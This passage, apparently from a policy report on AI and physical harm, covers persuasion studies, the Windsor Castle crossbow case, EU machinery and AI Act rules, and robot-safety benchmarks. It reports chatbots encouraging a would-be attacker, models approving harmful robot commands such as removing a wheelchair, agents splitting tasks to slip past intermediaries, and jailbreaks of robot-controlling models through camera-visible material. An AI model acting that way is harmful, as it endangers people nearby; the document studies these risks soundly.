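People in these experiments had also agreed to a long conversation with someone trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more everyday situation with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. These covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. Since chatbots can't force users into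 such conversations, Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the American midterm elections. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every million voters targeted, that would be 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. Chatbots with so few replies are a poor way to win an election, but a physical attack may require persuading only one person. None of these studies shows that a chatbot can find that person or talk them into violence.

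### The man with the crossbow

A British criminal case shows how hard it can be to say what a chatbot's words caused. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail had a loaded crossbow and told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created in the Replika app, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

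The *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) contain evidence on both sides. Chail told the chatbot, Sarai, that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. Three days before his arrest, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. A psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal state made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Chail also believed that he and Sarai would be together after death, and told the psychiatrist that this was quite a big motive.

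But Chail had formed the plan earlier that year and bought the crossbow in November, before he joined Replika on December 2. The chatbot had also written that his purpose was to live, and Chail told police that he gave himself up after remembering those words. Hilliard accepted that Chail had remembered them and abandoned the plan.

Chail pleaded guilty to three offences, including an attempt to injure or alarm the Sovereign under the Treason Act 1842, and was sentenced to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital. The judge treated the chatbot's messages as evidence of Chail's state of mind, and only Chail was punished. The case supports the claim that software without a body can contribute to physical danger, but it doesn't establish that this chatbot made the attack more likely overall.

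### An estimate of expected harm

A simple formula shows what the comparison between robots and software depends on:

Expected harm = N × p × s

An attempt is anything a system does, by mistake or on purpose, that could hurt someone. N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt leads to a physical effect (here, an injury), and s is the average severity of that effect.

Suppose each robot in a fleet of 2,000 makes 50 dangerous errors a year, while 10 million copies of an AI agent are in use and each makes five. For each injury, the victim misses ten working days. All the numbers in the table are invented.

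| | Robot fleet | Agent, if others catch most errors | Agent, if others catch fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 100,000 | 50 million | 50 million |
| Chance of an injury (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Working days lost per injury (s) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected working days lost per year | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

The agent does a tenth as much harm as the robots in one case and ten times as much harm as the robots in the other. The two systems are equally harmful when 1 in 500,000 of the agent's errors causes an injury. Even at that rate, an error by the agent is 500 times less likely to hurt anyone than an error by a robot.

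The result depends mainly on the chance of an injury because that is the hardest input to estimate. Companies can estimate attempts from logs, and agents could easily outnumber robots. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, while forecast humanoid shipments for 2026 are in the tens of thousands. Severity has equal weight in the formula, so a few disasters could outweigh many small injuries.

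Shared faults don't appear in the formula because they don't change the average. At the break-even point, the agent's 10 million copies cause an average of 100 injuries a year. If each copy fails independently, the yearly total would typically differ from that average by about 10 (the standard deviation), so almost every year would bring between 70 and 130 injuries. Suppose instead that the only danger is a faulty update, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would injure 10,000 people. The average is still 100 injuries a year, but they would all come in about one year in 100.

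If n copies each have a small chance q of injuring someone, the average number of injuries is nq. The standard deviation is about the square root of nq × [1 + (n − 1)r], where r is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. With 10 million copies and an average of 100 injuries, a correlation of 0.001 raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 1,000. The same formula applies to robot fleets, but 2,000 robots can reach far fewer people than 10 million agents.

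The average stays the same only if injuries are no worse when thousands happen at once. But 10,000 injuries in a week could overwhelm hospitals, which would make the injuries more severe.

### The people in between

The main objection to the effects view is that software has to rely on people, firms and laboratories that can refuse, notice something odd or fail. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a laboratory could reject the order, a courier could lose it and the recruit could call the police. Chail, the last person in a chain of this kind, stopped. The chances multiply, so if four intermediaries would each go along with a suspicious request one time in ten, only one attempt in 10,000 would get through all four. Refusals can also raise the alarm, so a system that keeps trying may have its accounts blocked.

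Defenders of the effects view reply that an agent can split a task so that no one sees the whole. A laboratory makes one harmless-looking ingredient, a shop supplies another and a courier carries a sealed box. If splitting the task this way gives each of four intermediaries a 95% chance of doing its part, the chain has an 81% chance of success.

However, splitting usually takes more steps, and if each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, all 20 will succeed only 36% of the time. Whoever puts the pieces together may also see enough to become suspicious. The reply therefore matters most for a malicious user with a capable agent, or for an agent that pursues a harmful goal of its own. An honest mistake, such as the retailer's purchasing agent ordering the wrong solvent, already looks like an ordinary order without any splitting.

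Experiments could measure much of this. Researchers could send laboratories, hired workers and device companies safe imitations of a harmful task, some whole and some split into parts, and compare how often they refuse. Researchers could also run copies of one model in many settings and check whether the copies fail on the same inputs. Accident investigators could record whether an AI system gave the order that led to an injury. They would also need to count the tasks that ended safely, because a count of injuries alone doesn't give a rate.

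The samples would have to be large. By a standard statistical rule, if no injury occurs in m independent attempts, we can be about 95% confident that the true chance is below 3/m. To show that the agent in the example was safer than the robots, a company would need 1.5 million logged dangerous errors without an injury. Even that wouldn't rule out a rare shared fault, since logs from good years contain little information about a future bad update. Frequent refusals of split tasks would strengthen the separate-rules view. The effects view would be stronger if split tasks often succeeded or if there were evidence of shared faults.

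### Capability, effect or access

The effects view can lead to three different kinds of rule. Each would deal differently with the purchasing agent and its solvent.

A rule based on capability gives developers duties according to what their models can do. It might require a developer to test whether a model can plan the purchase of dangerous chemicals, and to add safeguards before release. The AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models work partly in this way. A single safeguard or fault in a model can affect all its users. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories, but they were far worse at promoting them when instructed to give only accurate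 information.

Capabilities also vary between developers. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. But the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that a model's test results are a poor measure of the harm it causes in use. A rule based on capability could also miss a simple program that controls a powerful pump.

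A rule based on effect bases duties and liability on the harm that a system causes or could foreseeably cause. If the wrong solvent burned a worker, the retailer or the agent's supplier would be liable on the same terms as if the warehouse robot had caused the burn. This rule is closest to Balkin's view that the central question is how to divide responsibility among people when an AI system or a robot injures someone. Liability would be hard to prove, because many people contribute to a modern program, and Balkin expects companies to take credit for a system's useful surprises and deny responsibility for its harmful ones. In a case like Chail's, a court would also have to decide whether the same chatbot had encouraged an attack, prevented it or both.

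A rule based on access gives duties to whoever controls the step at which an instruction becomes physical, such as a chemical supplier, a lock maker, a cloud laboratory or a website where AI agents hire people. A chemical supplier, for example, might have to check that the warehouse receiving a solvent can store it safely. This works whichever model placed the order, even if its developer is abroad or unknown. But it also adds costs for human customers, and a task carefully split into smaller steps could get past it. It wouldn't help much with persuasion, because a chatbot can reach its reader without going through a supplier. A robot's maker builds the access point into the product, so an access rule for robots would look much like the machinery law that makers already have to follow.

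## The case for leaving machines to product-safety law, and the European Union's 2026 choice

Supporters of the sector view would build on the machinery law that robot makers already follow. They accept that a robot's AI can cause it to crush someone, but they don't think this calls for a new kind of law. An inspector has to judge a machine's arm, brakes, guards and software together, because the same software fault can be deadly in one machine and harmless in another with a good mechanical stop. A separate AI law would divide that judgement between two sets of rules and make companies document the same hazard twice.

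In July 2026, EU lawmakers accepted much of this argument. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of the AI Act's direct duties for machinery and required the European Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law. Whether machinery law can accommodate these duties depends partly on how it already deals with machines that learn.

### How the Machinery Regulation works

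*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It defines machinery as an assembly of parts joined "for a specific application", with at least one moving part and a drive system that doesn't rely directly on human or animal effort. A machine that lacks only the software for that application still counts, so a maker can't avoid the rules by selling the body first and the program later.

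A warehouse robot fits this definition. The Regulation excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, military and police machines, and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. It also excludes household appliances that fall under EU law on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is probably such an appliance, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that does housework would be one.

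Under this law, software can be a product in its own right if it counts as a safety component. Its maker must sell it separately and intend it to perform a safety function, its failure must put people in danger, and the machine must be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A program that uses camera images to stop a robot arm when someone comes close could qualify, but one that only moves the arm would not, although a fault in it could also hurt someone.

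The European Union extended the old law because a Commission report of February 2020 had found gaps in how it dealt with AI, connected devices and robotics. The new provisions cover machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that works with some autonomy. The control system of such a machine must:

- keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space"
- record data on the safety decisions that software makes, and keep the data for a year
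- let people correct the machine at any time to keep it safe

The maker's risk assessment must cover changes in behaviour and software updates that the maker can foresee at the time of sale. Neither the machine nor its operator may alter settings or rules in a dangerous way, even while the machine is learning. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

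Anyone who modifies a machine in a way its maker didn't plan takes on the maker's duties if the change creates a danger that requires new guards or similar protection. If the retailer gave its warehouse robot a faster AI model, the retailer might have to reassess the robot as its maker would. Hobbyists who modify a robot for their own use are exempt. These rules partly address the worry that a developer can alter an AI model overnight, but they help less when an update creates a danger that nobody notices.

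Perlo and colleagues consider the limit on task and movement space a poor fit for general-purpose robots. A defender of the sector view can reply that the limit is working as it should, because a maker who can't define what a robot is for can't show that it is safe. Such a maker could start by selling a robot that only unloads dishwashers. This reply depends on authorities insisting on narrow definitions, and the Regulation doesn't specify how narrow a task has to be.

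It doesn't define "self-evolving" either. The term clearly covers a robot that keeps learning after sale. It may not cover a model that a developer trains once and then freezes, although its behaviour can be just as hard to predict.

The general requirements also apply to robots that balance. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over, a power failure must not create a hazard, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. A humanoid that collapses when its battery fails seems to break the first two rules. But if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the maker only has to come as close to it as possible. So the Regulation covers the stopping problem that Ding and colleagues studied, but it doesn't settle how much safety is enough.

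### Who has to check a robot

For most machinery, the maker carries out the conformity assessment alone, because the company that designed a machine is thought to know it best. Makers of 19 listed kinds of equipment, including portable chainsaws and some metal presses, can do this only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they must bring in an outside body.

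Equipment on a shorter list must always be assessed by an outside body. The list includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the outside body assesses only the built-in systems.

Humanoids are on neither list. A maker whose humanoid has no self-evolving safety software can therefore do its own assessment, even though no harmonised standard for balancing robots exists yet. A chainsaw maker who departs from the harmonised standards can't do that. The software that keeps a humanoid upright might put it on the shorter list, since developers often train such software by machine learning. That would depend on whether the software counts as self-evolving and whether balancing counts as a safety function.

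The European Union did let the Commission correct the lists without a new statute. The Commission can add a category of machinery after weighing how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect and whether it is reversible. A category belongs on the shorter list if it carries a serious risk and, for example, lacks harmonised standards or is too new for existing methods of risk assessment to be reliable. Humanoids seem to meet both of those conditions. A member state worried about a missing category can oblige the Commission to assess it. The Commission would also have to consider accident records, and there are few for humanoids. Still, this would be a quicker route than a separate robot law to the compulsory certification that Perlo and colleagues want.

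The value of an outside assessment depends on how much the assessor can find out. Authorities can demand a machine's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as "unambiguous and understandable to humans". A conventional controller's code fits that description, but a trained model's behaviour depends largely on millions or billions of numbers that an inspector can't read in the same way.

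### The AI Act's two routes to high-risk status

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* sets out the amended rule for both routes, through a product or through a use. Annex I lists the product laws that count. A safety component of a product under one of these laws, or an AI system that is itself such a product, is high-risk only if that law also requires a third-party conformity assessment.

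The other route to high-risk status covers the uses listed in Annex III. A provider, meaning the company that develops a system or has it developed, can avoid high-risk status under this route by documenting that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

The retailer's purchasing agent doesn't qualify as high-risk by either route, because it isn't part of a regulated product and buying boxes isn't on the list of uses. The warehouse robot's safety software might qualify through the product route. If the robot's software also scored the people who work beside it, that function could qualify through Annex III, which covers monitoring and evaluating workers. The AI Act would still apply in full to that function after the 2026 change.

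The two sections of Annex I treat manufacturers differently. The maker of a Section A product must comply with both the product law and the AI Act's high-risk duties, and compliance with both is usually checked in one assessment. These duties cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For Section B products, which have included cars and aircraft from the start, the AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk, but almost none of its duties apply directly. Manufacturers have to meet the others only when EU institutions write them into the product law.

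### The deal over machinery

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, when the standards and national authorities that companies needed for the AI Act were running late. *AI Act Omnibus*, from the privacy and AI governance association IAPP, reports that the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, had agreed on later deadlines by the negotiating session of April 28, 2026. They were still divided over AI in regulated products.

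Parliament wanted to move product laws from Section A to Section B. Conventus Law, a legal news service, reports that Germany backed moving some or all of them, and that the aim was to avoid double regulation. The Council resisted, and the talks collapsed at around two in the morning, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak complained afterwards that Big Tech was probably celebrating while European companies that "did their homework" faced "regulatory chaos". She was criticising the failed talks, not the machinery proposal, but her complaint also suggests that companies already prepared for the AI Act gain less from a switch to other rules.

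Böcker and Strehlau (2026), of the law firm Osborne Clarke, report that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on May 7. Parliament adopted its position on June 16, the Council followed on June 29, and the regulation took effect on July 27.

The European Union moved only machinery out of Section A. Toys, lifts and medical devices stayed, so the maker of a surgical robot with high-risk AI still has to follow the AI Act directly, while the maker of a warehouse robot doesn't, even if both robots use the same model. The EU justified the move by the "specific nature" of machinery and by possible overlaps between machinery law and the AI Act, but other product laws overlap with the AI Act too. A better justification is that machinery law already had provisions on machines that learn. As a smaller concession to makers of other products, the Commission must specify by August 2, 2027, where it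 can limit AI Act duties because a product law gives equal or better protection.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk AI in Section A products |
| By August 2, 2028 | Equivalent AI requirements must apply under machinery law |

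The Commission must add the machinery requirements through delegated acts, secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, along with its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, and provide a level of protection consistent with the Act's. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, makers can use AI Act standards. A high-risk system that meets those standards is presumed to meet machinery law's requirements for such systems.

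An online guide, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, describes the protection as "relocated" and not dropped. That is fair for the rules on how a maker designs, documents and monitors a system, but some other duties are missing from the list the Commission has to copy.

Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, but the duty doesn't apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery. A company that builds a robot on somebody else's model would have to negotiate for the information, or rely on the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must give to companies that build on them.

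The AI Act also requires employers to inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That duty will no longer cover AI in machinery, so whether employers must inform workers will depend on other labour and workplace-safety law.

### A motion planner sold for efficiency

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot buys a motion planner, an AI program that chooses the robot's routes and speeds. The planner's supplier advertises it as a way to move more boxes per hour. Is the planner a safety component?

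Recital 7 of the Omnibus, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's binding articles, treats a safety function as a purpose that the provider chooses. It excludes systems intended solely for performance optimisation, automation or convenience. Read alone, the recital would let a provider avoid high-risk status by describing the product carefully.

The binding definition is wider. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The European Union added Article 6(1a), which excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation and similar functions. But Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. The planner is therefore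 a safety component if a bad route could injure someone, regardless of how its supplier advertises it.

In May, before the Omnibus became law, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. The draft treats a similar case the same way. An AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire, an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating isn't one if the worst result is discomfort or a higher bill. The danger has to be more than theoretical. The draft also covers AI supplied as a remote service, so running the planner on a distant server wouldn't take it outside the rules.

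The new paragraphs narrow the definition in one way. Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property. A planner sold for efficiency therefore appears to fall outside the definition if its worst error would be to crush a pallet of boxes with nobody nearby.

A safety component is high-risk only if machinery law also requires an outside assessment. Whether the planner is high-risk therefore depends on what else protects the people around the robot. The table shows how the two laws apply to three versions of the planner, all sold for efficiency.

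| What the planner does | Safety component under the AI Act? | Outside assessment under machinery law? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks short routes, while a separate scanner reliably stops the robot near people | No, if the scanner catches every dangerous error | No | No |
| Also sets cornering speed, and a bad choice could tip a load onto someone before the scanner reacts | Yes, because its failure endangers people | Arguably not, because fast cornering isn't a protective measure | Arguably not |
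| Keeps the robot away from people, with no separate scanner | Yes | Yes, if it counts as self-evolving | Yes, if it counts as self-evolving |

The second version is the hardest to classify. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure. The maker could argue that the planner only moves boxes. An authority could answer that planning is the protective measure if nothing else keeps the load upright. The maker's risk assessment would probably settle the matter, since it must set out how the maker reduces each risk.

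This arrangement gives makers a reason to put a simple, independent safety device between the AI and people, much as Barez recommends. As a result, the AI requirements due in 2028 may also reach fewer robots than seemed likely during the negotiations. In the case of the robot that hands a knife to a toddler, the AI that selected that action could be a safety component, because its malfunction endangers a child. But if the maker doesn't rely on that AI for a safety function, machinery law may not require an outside assessment, and the AI wouldn't be high-risk. The general machinery requirements would then be the main protection.

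### Whether a gap opens until 2028

Machinery will have no AI Act requirements, or copies of them, until August 2028. That wait is an obvious objection to moving machinery to Section B, but most of it comes from the postponement. Under the original timetable, the duties for AI in regulated products would have begun on August 2, 2027. The Omnibus delayed them by a year for products in both sections, so makers of medical devices have the same extra time as makers of robots.

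The move matters if the Commission is late. The duties for products in Section A begin automatically on August 2, 2028. Equivalent duties for machinery can begin only after the Commission has adopted its delegated acts and Parliament and the Council have had two months to object, a period either can extend by two months. There is some reason to doubt that the Commission will be on time, because the AI Act required it to issue guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2, 2026, and it was still consulting on a draft in May.

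Defenders of the sector view reply that machinery law applies in the meantime. From January 2027, errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, whether a programmer wrote the logic or a model learned it. A maker who finds that a machine is dangerous must correct, withdraw or recall it and inform the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that makers must assess risks against current technical standards even before harmonised ones appear, and should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A robot that injures a worker because of an AI fault could therefore be in breach of the law well before 2028.

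This is a good reply to the claim that there will be no rules, but part of the gap remains. Suppose a maker trains a robot to detect people, but very few of the training images show wheelchair users. Machinery law forbids the resulting hazard. The AI Act's rules on training data would also require the maker to examine the images, which could reveal the problem before anyone gets hurt. Without those rules, finding the fault depends on whether the maker thinks to test for it.

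The substitute standards may not help makers much at first either, because a maker can't benefit from a standard until it exists. The AI Act's own standards are late, and their delay was one of the main reasons for the Omnibus.

The gap could last beyond 2028 for older models. Under the AI Act, a company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can go on selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. If the Commission gave machinery the same exemption, a robot launched in July 2028 could stay on sale for years under the old requirements. The exemption would be less useful to makers who keep improving their robots' AI, because a significant design change would end it.

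### Standards for robots that can fall over

The standards that machinery law relies on are unfinished for humanoids. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained that the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, that ISO 10218 for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and that ISO 13482 for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

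Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, published by Novanta, a technology company in the working group. The committee draft that ISO had under review in June 2026 covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. A second part will cover fitting these robots into particular applications. ISO is drafting a separate standard for industrial mobile robots that do not need active control to balance.

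The draft's definition is more useful than "humanoid" because it is based on the hazard that makes these machines hard to stop. It would cover a four-legged inspection robot but not a humanoid body on a stable wheeled base.

The draft applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It excludes robots that an operator steers continuously, and this omission matters if a company uses remote operators for work that a humanoid's AI can't yet do. It also doesn't cover hazards from dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal.

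The German standards institute, DIN, lists a European version, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, as a project that began on January 9, 2026. Following the published standard would give makers a presumption of conformity in the EU only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If ISO keeps to its timetable, it will finish the first part around July 2028, about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation begins to apply. Until then, makers of factory humanoids will have to justify their own methods for ensuring that the robots stop and fall safely. For robots in homes, ISO refers makers to other standards such as ISO 13482.

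## What happens when general AI models control robots

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. If that training still worked when a model controlled a robot, an inspector could test the model once and then check each machine by ordinary methods. Otherwise, someone would have to test the model again in each new body. Whether the training still works depends partly on how the model's output reaches the motors.

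### From an instruction to a motor command

A vision-language-action model produces the movements itself. Google DeepMind made one by giving Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, further training on robot actions, as *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes. Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. A typical model of this kind works as follows:

1. The model divides each camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also turns the words of the instruction into numbers.
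2. A neural network processes the images and words together, which lets it connect the word "cup" with the patches that show the cup.
3. The network outputs an action, often as seven numbers. Three set how far the gripper moves, three set how far it rotates, and one opens or closes it.
4. The robot's controller calculates the joint movements that would produce this action and drives the motors.
5. The cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats, usually several times a second.

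OpenVLA, a widely used open model, picks each of the seven numbers from 256 possible values. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way along an axis, neighbouring values are about 0.4 millimetres apart. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs continuous values. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which describes a set of safety tests for AI agents, notes that such models usually need extra training for the tasks they will do.

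Developers train these models largely on recordings of people operating robots, teaching them to predict the operator's next movement. A model that outputs only movements can't write that it won't help, as a chatbot can, so to refuse a dangerous request it can do little more than hold still. It is unlikely to learn to do this if the recordings never show an operator holding still in response to such a request.

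A model can also plan the task and leave the movements to other software, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 does. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) demonstrates this with a general model. Argon had to stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside, using a robot arm it had no special training to control. The arm's wrist camera supplied images overlaid with a two-centimetre grid. Argon read positions from the grid, called functions such as "grasp" and "place", and checked a new image after each turn. The instructions let it choose between a quick attempt with two to four calls and a careful one with up to 20. In another demonstration, Argon built a simulated pedal bin and practised on it before making Spot, a four-legged robot, step on the real pedal.

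Many systems combine the two methods. Google DeepMind (2025) built its planning and action models from the same core Gemini family and trained them on different data. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that, with the current versions, a robot can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

A planner combined with an action model is easier to supervise than an action model alone, because the planner can refuse in words and ordinary software can block a bad command before the robot moves. But the planner's commands don't specify every movement, so it may approve "put the knife in the drawer" with no information about the path the blade will take.

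### Safe text and safe actions

Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planning model, is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports that the two comply about equally well with policies against harmful content, so training for robotics apparently didn't undo the safety training for text.

The card covers physical safety separately, with its own tests. It also includes an instruction not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including in places where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Read strictly, that instruction would rule out using the model in many factories.

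Content policies miss many physical dangers because the wording of a dangerous request can be harmless. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues give the example of handing someone a cup of coffee, which is dangerous if the coffee is hot and the person is a child. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests models on such facts and on spotting danger in images and in videos of safe scenes that become unsafe. A newer Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests how a planning model uses this knowledge, including whether it refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

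*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on requests that a robot might receive. Every model approved at least one instruction that could cause serious harm, and several approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. The models also treated people differently based on characteristics such as disability and religion. No robot acted on the models' answers, and the models are now old, but the tests show that a model can be unsafe for controlling a robot even before it is connected to one.

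SafeAgentBench (2024) went further by letting models act in simulated homes. It has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, of nine agents using GPT-4 as the underlying model, the most cautious refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. Another agent, ProgPrompt, refused 7% and produced the hazardous result in 51%.

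In the remaining 42% or so of tasks, ProgPrompt apparently neither refused nor produced the hazardous result, so much of its apparent safety came from failing to complete tasks. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models may refuse far more often. But if a newer model refused no more often and completed every task it accepted, hazardous results would rise from 51% to 93%.

In AGENTSAFE, a 2025 benchmark with 1,350 hazardous tasks, even models that perceived their surroundings well refused almost none of the tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes from these tests that many agents recognise hazards but still don't act safely.

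Refusing dangerous requests wouldn't solve every problem, because an ordinary task can become dangerous halfway through. For example, a tea towel might fall beside the burner while a robot is heating a pan of oil. Safety software that only blocks commands can leave the robot standing beside the hot pan. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that the robot should remove the hazard and then finish the job. IS-Bench tests models on 388 such risks in 161 household scenarios. Models prompted to reason about safety behaved more safely but completed fewer tasks.

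Nearly all of these results come from simulated households, where a model won't encounter a cracked handle or an unexpected visitor unless someone programmed it in. The results are better evidence that a model's safe behavior in text doesn't carry over to controlling a robot than of how often a real robot would hurt someone.

### Finishing the job without causing damage

A robot can behave dangerously even when it completes its task. SafeVLA-Bench tests for this by checking whether safety conditions hold throughout a simulated task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that models with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of attempts. In a simulated kitchen called RoboCasa, 38–56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety condition.

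The tabletop figures imply that many successful attempts were also unsafe. If a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts and is unsafe in 28%, at least 18% of attempts must be both successful and unsafe, since only 10% failed. A buyer who looked only at success rates would miss this. Breaking a safety condition doesn't necessarily injure anyone, though, and some of these conditions may protect only objects.

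Companies, too, tend to publish success rates. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, an Apollo 2 humanoid controlled by Google DeepMind's models picked parts and packed them into kits, succeeding 96% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That rate doesn't show whether a failure meant leaving a part in a bin or dropping it on someone's foot.

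There is less evidence from real robots. In one evaluation, a leading general model controlled a robot's gripper directly, and the researchers halted the trials after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

In a 2025 experiment called Butter-Bench, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put general models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. Simple software handled the driving, so the test measured how well the models planned and understood their surroundings. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people steering the same robot completed 95%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robots, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

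Models have improved greatly since then. Rao reports that Argon scores 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical space, higher than any other leading model. But ERQA consists of questions, so it doesn't test whether a model can control a robot. Rao also includes demonstrations of robots succeeding at tasks, but they don't show how many attempts this took.

Models still have difficulty judging how far a task has progressed. Hansen and Xu asked Gemini Robotics ER 2 to sort frames from videos of tasks into five stages of completion, and it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A robot that misjudges the stage might let go of a light bulb before screwing it in fully.

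Developers don't rely on the model alone to protect people. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the company's feature for stopping robots near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The feature can supplement the light beams and safety controllers that engineers know how to certify, but it can't replace them.

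### Robots that follow manipulated instructions

People can manipulate language models into carrying out harmful instructions that the models would normally refuse. In 2024, researchers first showed that this also works when a language model controls a robot. The robot can then make a harmful movement, whereas a manipulated chatbot usually produces harmful text.

Newer models resist manipulation better. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test of whether robots carry out unsafe requests that look routine. EconoTimes reports that the company also said Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of manipulation attempts and Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%, but it does not say whether these were scores on the new test. At those rates, about five of every 1,000 attempts would succeed against Argon and 180 against ER 2.

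A determined person can try more than once. If attempts were independent, four would give a 55% chance of manipulating ER 2 at least once, and 100 would give a 39% chance with Argon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company might block the account well before 100 attempts. Still, a low failure rate offers less protection when someone is deliberately looking for inputs that cause failures.

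Researchers have shown that misleading material in a robot's surroundings can influence it through its cameras, and that harmful instructions can spread between robots that work together. A bystander with no account could therefore manipulate a robot without speaking to it, and banning users wouldn't help. AI agents without bodies have a similar weakness when they read web pages, but a robot in a public place encounters many more strangers than one in a locked warehouse.

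### The record of real injuries

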